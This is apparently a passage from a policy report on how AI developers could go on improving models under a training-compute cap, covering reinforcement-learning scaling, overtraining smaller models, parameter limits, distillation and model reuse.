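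DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison, since the company applied RL directly to a pre-trained model. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps. Epoch AI put the compute this took at a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute, while Khatri and colleagues, citing DeepSeek's paper, give 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75%. Counting FLOP instead of GPU-hours should not explain the higher figure, because RL uses chips less efficiently, which would make its share of FLOP smaller than its share of GPU-hours. The lower figure is therefore more plausible.

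Developers then increased RL compute quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that it was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with 4–5x a year for pre-training compute. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. At the launch of Grok 4, xAI showed a chart suggesting that the model had used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Epoch AI counts both in its estimates of training compute, so roughly half of the 5e26 FLOP it attributes to Grok 4 would be RL.

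Some developers have since used more compute after pre-training than during it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled RL up 20-fold on the same pre-trained model, and that post-training took more compute than the base model's pre-training. Nobody outside Cursor has confirmed either claim. Tenfold growth in RL compute every few months must end around this point, because once RL is a large part of a developer's total compute, it can't keep growing much faster than the total.

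### Ord's estimate of what RL compute is worth

In October 2025, Ord made the best-known estimate of how much pre-training RL can replace, starting from OpenAI's o1 chart. One half of the chart plots AIME scores against RL compute and the other plots them against inference compute. Neither horizontal axis has numbers, but both are logarithmic and appear to cover a factor of 100. Over that range, more RL raised the score by about 33 points, from 33% to 66%, while more inference raised it by roughly 60. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so RL needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain. Ten times as much RL compute is therefore worth about √10, or 3, times as much inference compute.

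Ord looked for the same pattern in later models. In OpenAI's chart for o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the AIME score from about 26% to 88%, which fits the slope he found. o3 had ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. o3 also needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks, but this supports the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3, and Ord infers that figure from the rule itself.

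He then cites two estimates that 100 times as much training compute is worth about 1,000 times as much inference. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, six instead of three, so matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training takes about 1,000,000 times as much RL. In general, matching x times as much pre-training takes about x³ times as much RL.

Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. To get a comparable improvement from RL alone, starting from Grok 4, xAI would need a million data centres the size of the 200,000-GPU one it used. Ord expected RL to give perhaps one more cheap improvement and concluded that developers would then depend on inference. He also believed that pre-training had stalled, but the later figures from OpenAI are evidence against this.

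### How firm the estimate is

The estimate rests on limited data, all from one company and mostly about maths. Ord's only evidence that other developers do no better is that their models perform about as well as OpenAI's. The University of Oxford's record of the preprint, *How well does reinforcement learning scale* (2025), lists it as not peer reviewed. Small errors can also change the estimate greatly because it multiplies exponents. If RL's line were as steep as the one for inference, the estimate would fall from a million to a thousand.

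Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026), accepts that a given gain often takes less compute through more inference than through more RL, but recommends taking the 10,000x figure "with a grain of salt". OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it took a small part of the training budget, and methods have probably improved since. Epoch AI points to experiments by Khatri and colleagues, in which their method, ScaleRL, had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the widely used algorithm behind DeepSeek's model. Those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they show that the slope can change, but not what it is at the largest scale.

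Amodei made a stronger claim to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, saying that Anthropic sees "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training" across many kinds of task. He gave no figures. He said performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time, which also fits Ord's charts, so he and Ord could both be right about the shape of the line and still disagree about its steepness.

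### Ceilings

A straight line can't continue forever on a test with a maximum score, and the larger experiments show where it bends. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to train models of modest size by RL, mostly on maths. They found that the pass rate R after compute C follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling it approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made 91% of its possible gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. The first tenfold increase beyond C_mid therefore adds 41 percentage points of the possible gain, and the second adds 8.

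The curve, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, closely predicted the results of the remaining 50,000. But it describes one model learning from one fixed set of about 53,000 problems. More compute meant going over the same problems again, so the plateau may partly come from running out of new material. Cursor, by contrast, never trains on the same task twice.

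Several changes raised the ceiling. In one set of experiments, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer attempts also raised it, though progress was slower at first. A larger base model helped most clearly. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family used a sixth of the RL compute to pass the 8-billion-parameter model's best result.

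The last result matters for a cap because it suggests that pre-training and RL work best together. Cursor found something similar when it gave three copies of a smaller coding model different amounts of extra pre-training, followed by identical RL. The copies that predicted code better also earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained on human chess games and then with RL kept benefiting from longer pre-training when they had many attempts. A developer that does less pre-training may therefore get less from each unit of RL.

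### What the newer results add

Chen and colleagues show that a better procedure can make RL work where ordinary methods fail. They took a model with only half a billion parameters and trained it on several worked solutions, some written by a stronger model, for each problem it couldn't solve. They then used more attempts per problem during RL. Accuracy on four sets of maths problems rose by an average factor of 3.76. On one set, it rose from 24.7% to 40.7%, whereas ScaleRL lowered it to 19.1%.

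The model was very weak, however, and some of the gain came from its teacher. On a separate test of general reasoning, it improved only from 6.0% to 6.8%, which is within the margin of error. This fits Ord's suspicion that RL makes models better at what they practise but brings less of the broad, unplanned improvement that came with larger pre-training runs. Developers can respond by adding practice tasks in more fields, so the supply of good tasks may limit RL as much as compute does.

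Evidence from commercial models is harder to interpret. With the 20-fold increase in RL compute, Cursor's score on its internal coding benchmark rose from 38.0 to 44.2, and its scores on two public coding benchmarks rose from 56.9 to 65.9 and from 40.0 to 47.9. These gains amount to five to seven points for each tenfold increase in RL compute. The newer model also learned to produce a chain of thought before acting, so the extra compute may explain only part of the gains. Cursor also reports that Composer 2's average results and its best result from several attempts both improved during RL, whereas the models in the study by Oh and colleagues lost much of their ability to benefit from retries.

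Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, attribute the major recent gains to more RL compute, but companies changed data, algorithms and base models at the same time. Public research at the largest scale is scarce. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) still found few earlier works on the subject, and its largest run, which trained a game-playing agent, used 1e19 FLOP, about a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's training compute.

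### Reinforcement learning under a cap

A tenfold increase in RL compute can raise total training compute slightly or substantially, depending on how much RL a developer already does. If RL uses r times as much compute as pre-training, the increase multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10r) / (1 + r).

| RL compute relative to pre-training | Total training compute after 10x more RL |
|---|---|
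| 1% | 1.09x |
| 10% | 1.8x |
| 100% | 5.5x |
| 1,000% | 9.2x |

Ord thinks that OpenAI was near the top of this table when it moved from o1 to o3. It used perhaps 9% more training compute and got an improvement that would otherwise have taken three times as many tokens for every answer. A developer that already uses equal amounts of compute for RL and pre-training would have to increase its total training compute 5.5-fold for the same improvement.

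A cap on all training FLOP would tightly constrain a developer in that position. Suppose pre-training and RL each use 2.5e26 FLOP, and the cap lets the 5e26 total grow by 1.58x a year. If the developer keeps pre-training fixed, RL can grow 2.16x in the first year, to 5.4e26 FLOP. By Ord's rule, this gives only about the same gain as using 1.5 times as much inference. After three years, RL could be about seven times its original size, which gives about the same gain as using 2.6 times as much inference.

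If Ord is right, the developer would gain more by using its allowance to grow pre-training. Growing RL 2.16x gives about the same gain as growing pre-training 1.3x, but the same FLOP could grow pre-training 2.16x. If gains from the two add, the best division of compute is three parts pre-training to one part RL. Developers may still prefer more RL, because text contains few examples of some skills, such as carrying out long tasks with software tools.

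Under a cap on pre-training alone, only the developer's total compute would limit RL. In the earlier example, suppose pre-training and RL each start at a tenth of that total. After three years, the cap holds pre-training to about a seventh of what it would have reached at a constant share, while RL can stay at a tenth. By Ord's rule, making up the difference would take more than 300 times as much RL. Even if the developer stopped serving customers and running experiments and put all its remaining compute into RL, it could do only about ten times as much, equivalent to about twice as much pre-training. If RL's slope were twice as steep as Ord estimates, the tenfold increase would be equivalent to about 4.6 times as much pre-training, still less than the sevenfold gap.

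This calculation probably understates what RL could do for a capped developer. Ord's rule compares models that reason for the same length of time, so it leaves out the longer chains of thought that RL made possible. A developer with spare chips would increase RL and inference together while improving its algorithms. But the ceilings Khatri and colleagues found mean that a base model held back by the cap may stop improving well before the developer runs out of compute for RL.

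## Training smaller models on more data

Long reasoning and RL both require the model to generate a very large number of tokens. A developer can do more of both on the same chips by overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more text than the standard recipe recommends.

### The compute-optimal rule

By the earlier rule of thumb, a run takes about 6 × N × D FLOP for N parameters and D training tokens. For the same compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best division by training more than 400 models and fitting a formula to their losses:

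L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text. As training compute, 6ND, increases, the loss is lowest if parameters and tokens each grow roughly with the square root of compute. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

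This contradicted advice from 2020 to use most of any extra compute on a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

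*Chinchilla scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later found errors in the formula's constants, but the corrected version agrees with the two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) also concluded that developers can still rely on the rule. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) adds evidence that 20 tokens per parameter is close to optimal on a different collection of training text.

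At 20 tokens per parameter, training takes 120 × N² FLOP, where N is the number of parameters. A run of 1e26 FLOP should therefore produce a model with √(1e26 / 120), or about 913 billion, parameters, trained on about 18 trillion tokens. If the developer halves the parameters and uses the same compute, the model has 456 billion parameters and trains on 36.5 trillion tokens, or 80 per parameter. Its loss is slightly worse, about what a compute-optimal model would reach with 15% less training compute, but each token it generates takes half as many FLOP.

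### Overtraining takes more training compute

An overtrained model needs more training compute to match a larger model's loss, and it saves compute only when it runs. The blog Educating Silicon calculated the extra compute from the corrected formula. The table gives its results, with the last column worked out from the others.

| Parameters, relative to the optimal model | Training tokens for equal loss | Training compute for equal loss | Tokens per parameter |
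|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1x | 1x | 20 |
| 50% | 2.5x | 1.26x | 100 |
| 40% | 4x | 1.59x | 200 |
| 30% | 8.9x | 2.66x | about 590 |
| 25% | 18.5x | 4.62x | about 1,500 |
| 20% | 77x | 15.4x | about 7,700 |

Meta's Llama 3 70B trained on about 200 tokens per parameter, which puts it in the 40% row. It should therefore have the same loss as a compute-optimal model with about 175 billion parameters, but it took about 1.6 times as much compute to train as that model would. Educating Silicon gives 260 billion, but it looked up the ratio of tokens per parameter in the column for total tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, beyond the 25% row.

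Two other methods reduce the compute needed per token. One is pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little, whereas overtraining starts with a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists pruning and overtraining as separate techniques, each with its own span. The other is to use a mixture-of-experts model, which is sparse, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters for each token. The FLOP per token depend on these active parameters, so the model can have many more in total without taking more compute to run. gpt-oss-120b, for example, uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. In the formula for training compute, N is the number of active parameters.

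### What a smaller model is worth under a cap

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated how far a developer should overtrain to reach a given loss with the least compute over the model's whole life. They minimised the sum of training compute, 6ND, and 2N for each token the model will later process, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For example, a developer that wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters, and expects the model to process 10 trillion tokens in use, needs the least compute if it trains a model with 13.6 billion parameters on 2.84 times as much data. Training takes 29% more compute, but total compute falls by 28%.

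A developer whose largest run is already at the cap can't make that exchange, because it has no spare training FLOP. It can still use the same FLOP to train a smaller model on more data and offset the slightly higher loss with longer reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute took 14.4 times as many tokens. At that rate, the half-size model, whose higher loss is equivalent to a 15% cut in training compute, needs about 1.2 times as many tokens at half the FLOP each. This suggests that overtraining cuts compute per task by about 40%, which lets a capped developer complete about 1.7 times as many tasks with the same chips. The estimate is rough because it relies on one score on one benchmark.

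Smaller models also save compute in RL and in generating training data. If the cap counts RL, a developer can generate and train on twice as many RL tokens under the cap with a model half the size. However, Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model needed much less RL compute to reach the same score, so part of this gain would disappear.

The benefit could be larger for repeated sampling. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same training compute and the same inference compute per question, so smaller models got more attempts. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters and about 27 attempts succeeded 49.9% of the time. The best model chosen by the standard rule, with 455 million parameters and about two attempts, succeeded 27.3% of the time. The overtrained models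 did better on all eight tests, and they still did better after fine-tuning on the three tests where the researchers tried it.

These models were tiny, with fewer than a billion parameters. A question counted as solved if any attempt was right, so the result applies best to code and proofs, where software can pick out the right attempt. Roberts and colleagues also didn't test RL, which can make extra attempts less useful.

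Overtraining helps least when a developer wants the best answers to a few hard problems. If longer reasoning has stopped helping, reducing the compute per token is of little use, and the developer wants the lowest loss it can get from its training compute. A cap could then push it back towards larger models. With the same training compute, a developer that normally trains on 200 tokens per parameter could return to 20 and reach a loss that would take an overtrained run 1.59 times as much compute. That gain equals a year of growth under a cap that allows 0.2 OOM a year, but it is available only once. The model would be about 3.2 times larger and use about 3.2 times as much compute per token, but a capped developer has plenty of inference compute.

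### How small a model can get

In *Go smol or go home* (2023), Harm de Vries put the "critical model size" at about 30% of the optimum and expected further shrinking at equal loss to become nearly impossible below it. He calculated that a model of this size needs twice the training compute using the original constants; the corrected constants give 2.66 times. He described 30% as a region of diminishing returns, and based it on the shape of a curve rather than on experiments. Compute does rise steeply for smaller models, however, reaching almost 600,000 times at 15% of the optimum in Educating Silicon's calculation.

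Sardana and colleagues looked for such a limit by training 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters. Each model's loss was still falling at the highest ratio of tokens to parameters they tried, which was 10,000 for the smallest model and 1,000 or lower for the others. They took this as evidence against a critical size, but de Vries's claim is about whether a small model can catch up with a larger one, and a model can keep improving without catching up. They also found that at very high ratios, extra tokens lower the loss more slowly than the formula predicts when its constants come from ordinary runs. Ruiloba Portilla therefore overstates the study's findings by saying that models can shrink this far "without an impact on loss".

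Because loss is an average, it also doesn't show whether a small model lacks some skills entirely. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, inserted examples of two invented tasks into ordinary training text at controlled frequencies and trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on it. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. A small model learns a little from a rare example, but updates from common text change the same parameters and erase that learning before the next example arrives. A larger model has room to keep it and build on it.

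In a simplified mathematical version of this setup, small models failed to learn the rare tasks even with unlimited data, so more training alone would not help. Huang and colleagues did not test overtrained language models, so they haven't shown directly that a heavily overtrained model has these gaps. They also note that a developer can teach a small model a rare task by including more examples of it in the training data or by training the model on it afterwards. To do this, the developer has to know which skill it wants.

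The supply of text may set a limit sooner. A model 30% of the size of the 913-billion-parameter model would need about 160 trillion training tokens to match it, more than ten times as many as leading models had trained on by the start of 2025.

### Whether frontier models are still shrinking

Ruiloba Portilla compared the sizes of published models with the sizes that the compute-optimal rule recommends for their training compute. The ratio of actual to recommended size falls to about 0.58 times its previous value each year, halving about every 15 months. Models can still grow in absolute terms. If training compute grows 5x a year, the recommended size grows by √5, or about 2.2x, so a model following the trend grows about 1.3x a year.

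The trend also reflects the move to sparse models, because Ruiloba Portilla counted only their active parameters. If a developer replaces an ordinary model with a sparse one of the same total size, the model appears to have shrunk. A speculative comment on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) puts the share of active parameters at about one in eight for GPT-4 and one in thirty for Kimi K2, a more recent open-weight model.

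Leading companies no longer publish the size of their models, so outsiders have to estimate it. In late 2024, Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* put GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters, probably a tenth as many as GPT-4. Epoch AI expected the next generation to be as large as GPT-4 or slightly larger, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*.

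*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's parameter count from the number of obscure facts it can recall, calibrated on 93 open-weight models of known size. It puts several recent flagship models, including GPT-5 Pro and Grok 4, between 0.6 and 2.2 trillion parameters. Any one estimate could be wrong by a factor of about three, and only two of the calibration models support the estimates above a trillion.

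*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses memorised passages to set lower limits on models' parameter counts. The limits exceed 400 billion for the main models from Google and Anthropic but stay near 110 billion for OpenAI's. The study suggests that OpenAI may have stopped enlarging its models, but lower limits can't show this because the true sizes could be many times larger.

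The research firm Omdia estimates that frontier models have grown more slowly, by only about 5% a year since 2021, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026). Models have probably grown since 2024, but it is unclear whether they are closer to the compute-optimal size. Another comment on *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Anthropic's Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, 800 billion of them active. By the 20-token rule, a model with that many active parameters is compute-optimal for a training run of about 8e25 FLOP, so if Anthropic used more than that, Mythos is still overtrained.

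### Would a cap on parameters bind harder?

A regulator could limit the number of parameters instead of training FLOP. The developer would then keep training a model of the permitted size on more text, and the table above gives estimates of the returns. Suppose the limit is 913 billion parameters, the optimal size for a run of 1e26 FLOP. Ten times the compute would give 200 tokens per parameter and match a compute-optimal run of 6.3e26 FLOP. Matching a compute-optimal run of 1.6e27 FLOP would take about 74 times the compute, and matching one of 2.5e27 FLOP would take 385 times.

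At first, the limit on parameters would be much looser than a growth cap. A developer whose runs grow 5x a year would reach the 6.3-fold gain in about a year and a half, compared with four years under a cap of 0.2 OOM a year. It would reach the 25-fold gain in less than four years, compared with seven under the growth cap. After that, more pre-training would add very little, so the limit on parameters would eventually be stricter than the growth cap.

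If models are already heavily overtrained when the rule takes effect, the parameter limit and the growth cap would be similarly tight for the first few years. For a developer starting at 200 tokens per parameter, the next 38-fold increase in compute is worth only about as much as a fourfold increase. If compute grows 5x a year, the 38-fold increase would take a little over two years, while the growth cap would allow a fourfold increase after three. All of these figures extend the formula to ratios where Sardana and colleagues found slower gains than predicted, so the parameter limit might constrain developers sooner.

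A limit on parameters would not restrict RL, longer reasoning or the number of copies, and each token would take little compute. The regulator would have to choose which parameters to count. If it counted only active ones, developers could build ever sparser models, and if it counted all of them, developers could divide the work among several specialised models that each stayed under the limit. A small model recalls fewer facts, but it can look up others with a search tool. If Huang and colleagues are right, the limit would mainly prevent the broad, unplanned abilities that come with size, and a developer could still train a small model directly on a particular rare skill.

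## Distillation and the reuse of existing models

A small model that fails to learn a skill from ordinary text can sometimes learn it through distillation from a larger model that already has it. A developer can also reuse an old model by continuing to train it or by building a larger one around its weights.

### Three kinds of distillation

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. Ordinary pre-training adjusts the model towards the token that actually came next, while the oldest kind of distillation adjusts a student model towards a teacher model's probabilities for all possible tokens. The developer has to run the teacher on all of the student's training text and read off these probabilities, so this method suits teachers that are open-weight or the developer's own.

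Training on written answers needs only the teacher's text. The teacher answers many prompts, often with its full chain of thought, and the student trains on these answers. They are samples from the teacher's probabilities, so with enough of them the student moves towards those probabilities. But according to *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, the student sees only the situations that the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, nothing in its training shows how to recover, and the errors build up over a long answer.

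On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write its own attempts, which the teacher grades token by token. A token's grade is log p_T − log p_S, where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave it. If the student gave a token 10% and the teacher 40%, the grade is +1.4, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 50% and the teacher 1%, the grade is −3.9. In one example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher gave its lowest grades to the tokens where the reasoning started to go wrong. The final answer was also wrong but got no penalty, because it followed predictably from the earlier steps.

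### Why a student learns more per FLOP

Raw text shows only one continuation of each passage. After "She poured herself a cup of", the text might have "tea", and the student would need many similar sentences to learn that "coffee" was almost as likely. A good teacher gives the student probabilities for both words from this one example. Training the student still takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, but each token carries more information and less random noise. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists noise reduction as one of several explanations for why distillation works and notes that researchers have not agreed on one.

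DistilBERT was an early success, distilled from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train. More recently, Meta used a very large model called Behemoth to teach the small and mid-sized models of its Llama 4 family. Meta "codistilled" at least one of them, Maverick, meaning it trained the teacher and the student at the same time.

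The 3% figure leaves out the teacher. With the usual rule of thumb, the full compute for distilling from a teacher's probabilities is

6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T,

where N_S and N_T are the parameters of the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens used for distillation, and D_T is the number of tokens the teacher trained on. Take the earlier 913-billion-parameter model, which needed 1e26 FLOP, as the teacher, and distil it into a student with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 6e24 FLOP, and running the teacher on the same text takes 1.8e25. The student's training is then only about 5% of the total.

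Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, measured when distillation is worthwhile by training teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. If a teacher already existed, distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training did as well or better. Stronger teachers were also harder to imitate, and students eventually got worse as the teacher improved. A developer therefore can't compress an arbitrarily strong teacher into a small student.

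### Short answers or full reasoning

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, asked what kind of written answer improves a student model most for a given amount of training compute. They had one teacher, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters, answer the same prompts once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They then trained students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one of the two sets of answers and tested them on 18 benchmarks.

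Among students of equal size, those trained on full reasoning usually did better than those trained on short answers. On open-ended maths questions, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 74.7% with reasoning and 53.6% with short answers. But the reasoning answers were 5 to 20 times as long, so training on them took more compute. When Boizard and colleagues compared students trained with equal compute, larger students trained on short answers generally did better. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on short answers did about as well as a 3-billion-parameter student trained on reasoning, and took a fifth of the training compute. Boizard and colleagues are inconsistent about larger students. They report that reasoning was the most efficient choice on open-ended tasks from 7 billion parameters upwards, but also that no reasoning student matched a short-answer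 student with the same training compute.

The study compares two ways of distilling, so it doesn't measure the advantage of distillation over raw text. It also leaves out the teacher's compute and the pre-training of the students' base models, where larger students use far more compute. For a capped developer, the comparison at equal size matters more, because training on the teacher's answers takes very little compute. If the students trained on 1.3 million answers of 5,000 tokens each, a guess at the typical length, even a student with 913 billion parameters would use about 3.6e22 FLOP at this stage, less than a ten-thousandth of the example's starting allowance.

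### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Distillation can also replace much of the RL that a small model would otherwise need. Thinking Machines Lab cites a test by Alibaba's Qwen team on a small model that had already trained on a teacher's answers and scored 55.0% on AIME. RL raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. This result fits Ord's argument that a model learns little from each RL attempt, because in distillation the teacher gives feedback on every token.

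Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment in a simpler form and reported that on-policy distillation took 9 to 30 times less compute than training on written answers. The lower figure applies if the answers already exist, and the higher one includes the compute to write them. Both are rough because the company extrapolated how many written answers the student model would have needed.

These savings depend on someone having trained the teacher. The Qwen result leaves out the compute for the teacher's RL, which a developer that needs only one model can't avoid. A developer that wants a family of models can use one large RL run for all of them. Boizard and colleagues cite a DeepSeek comparison in which a model distilled from R1 averaged 71.55 across several benchmarks, while the same model trained only with RL averaged 58.45. In a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, the gap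 was much smaller, 60.71 to 58.91.

A student model trained only to imitate a teacher usually gets no better than the teacher. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* that the training signal is zero once the student's probabilities match the teacher's. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that on-policy distillation works only if the teacher and the student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student lacks.

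Adding a reward for correct answers might let a student improve further, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, found that simply combining this reward with the teacher's feedback didn't work. On-policy distillation improved their students quickly and then stalled, RL improved them slowly but steadily, and a mixture of both got worse late in training. Their method uses the teacher only when an attempt scores above average, to divide the reward among its tokens. Each token's share depends on how much more likely it was under the teacher than under the student. The method ignores the teacher for below-average attempts, because otherwise the tokens that were more likely under the teacher would get the largest penalties. Removing this exception lowered a 4-billion-parameter student's average score by 8.8 points.

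With the full method, the same student's average score across ten maths benchmarks rose from 46.33 to 58.96, nearly matching the 58.98 of its 8-billion-parameter teacher and beating the teacher on five of them. But RL without a teacher had already brought the student to 57.40, so the teacher's guidance added about 1.6 points. It added about 3 points for a weaker student from a different model family. These models are small, and the result doesn't show that a frontier model would gain as much.

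### Fine-tuning, kickstarting and model expansion

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several other ways of reusing a model. The simplest is fine-tuning, in which a developer continues to train a finished model on new data. This usually takes less than 1% of the original training compute and refines the model's abilities without adding many. But a developer could use much more compute and train on general data, which would amount to continuing pre-training while calling it fine-tuning.

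If a growth cap treated each continuation as a separate run, a model's total training compute could exceed the cap. In the running example, a developer could train a model with 5e26 FLOP and then continue training it each year with that year's full allowance. After three years the model would have used 4.5e27 FLOP, 2.3 times as much as the largest single run allowed at that point. With one continuation a year the ratio could never exceed 2.7, but a developer could exceed that by continuing training several times a year.

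Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning towards a threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose 15% because, by the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, about 14.4% more compute lowers the loss by 2%, a large enough drop to distinguish from chance variation. The calculation assumes that the extra compute has the same effect as more pre-training, which isn't true of RL. Epoch AI estimates that the training that turned GPT-4o into o1 stayed below that limit, so the 15% rule would not have counted it, even though it produced one of the largest recent gains.

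Two further techniques come from research on RL agents. In kickstarting, a new agent learns a task from scratch with the help of an already trained one, and it may surpass its teacher. Reincarnation is a broader term for using earlier agents to speed up the training of a new one. In model expansion, a developer copies a trained model's weights into part of a larger model, which then learns faster than it would from random starting values. Expansion would make a chain of continuations more useful, because overtraining a model of fixed size on ever more text soon brings diminishing returns.

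The table lists the savings that Pistillo and Villalobos collected and the years of growth each is equivalent to under a cap of 0.2 OOM a year.

| Technique | Reported saving | Equivalent years of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, for equal performance | 60% less compute | 2 |
| Model expansion | 20–76% less compute | 0.5–3 |
| Reincarnation, to surpass the earlier agent | 2–5x less compute | 1.5–3.5 |
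| Kickstarting, to match an agent trained from scratch | 9.6x fewer steps | about 5 |

The evidence comes from models far smaller than today's frontier models, and the figures for RL agents may not carry over to language models. Pistillo and Villalobos round the saving from reuse up to as much as tenfold, partly because some students are about ten times smaller than their teachers. But a smaller student may perform worse than its teacher, so the 60% figure, which compares models of equal performance, is a better guide for distillation.

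### What distillation can do under a cap

Distillation usually spreads an ability the teacher already has and makes it cheaper to use. Whether distillation can also improve the best model depends on where the teacher comes from.

**A teacher from before the cap.** Suppose a developer finished a training run of 2e27 FLOP just before the example's cap took effect. For about three years, nobody could lawfully train another model that large, but the developer could use this one to teach students. It would gain a smaller model with similar abilities, which could reason for longer or do more RL on the same chips. Its best model would be no better, because it already has the teacher. The advantage would shrink as the allowance rose toward the compute used to train the teacher, though Busbridge and colleagues found that some students reached a lower loss than their teachers, so an outdated teacher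 may still be of some use. If a government announced the cap in advance, developers would have a strong reason to finish very large runs before it began.

A developer that is behind can train its model on answers from a competitor's model. Researchers trained Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, on answers from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, using about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute. Thinking Machines Lab mentions a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that reached 69.7% on the AIME math exam after training on 800,000 prompts with answers by DeepSeek's R1. If the same cap applies to every developer, distillation narrows the gaps between them without making the best model more capable. If the cap applies in only some countries, developers there can follow an uncapped leader, but they need training of their own to catch up.

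Distillation limits how closely developers can follow the leading models. A company that sells access to its model usually provides text. That is enough for training on written answers, but on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for tokens that the student wrote. A developer can always get those from an open-weight model, though a teacher from another model family may be a poor match. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, pure on-policy distillation from such a teacher helped a 1.5-billion-parameter student less than RL without a teacher did. Students trained on written answers can also pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. How much Chinese developers gain from distilling American models is disputed.

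**A teacher trained within the cap.** Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer needs only one model and all compute counts toward the cap, training a teacher first always gives a worse result than training the final model directly. A cap on each run separately would allow more total compute, since the teacher and the student could each use the full amount. But the teacher could still be no stronger than a model the cap allows.

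The developer can get around this by giving the teacher far more inference compute than users would get. If longer reasoning can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute, as the GPQA-Diamond results suggest, the teacher might write answers like those of a model the example's cap would not allow for five years. The student trains on those answers, and the developer can then use the improved student as the next teacher.

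Distillation takes little compute. Suppose a teacher with 913 billion parameters uses a million tokens on each of a million problems, and the developer keeps the best 10,000 tokens of reasoning for each. Generating the teacher's answers takes about 1.8e24 FLOP, and training a student of the same size on the reasoning kept takes about 5.5e22, roughly a thirtieth as much. If the rule counts only the student's training, it misses nearly all the compute behind the improvement. Even if it counts everything, the total is less than 0.4% of the starting allowance.

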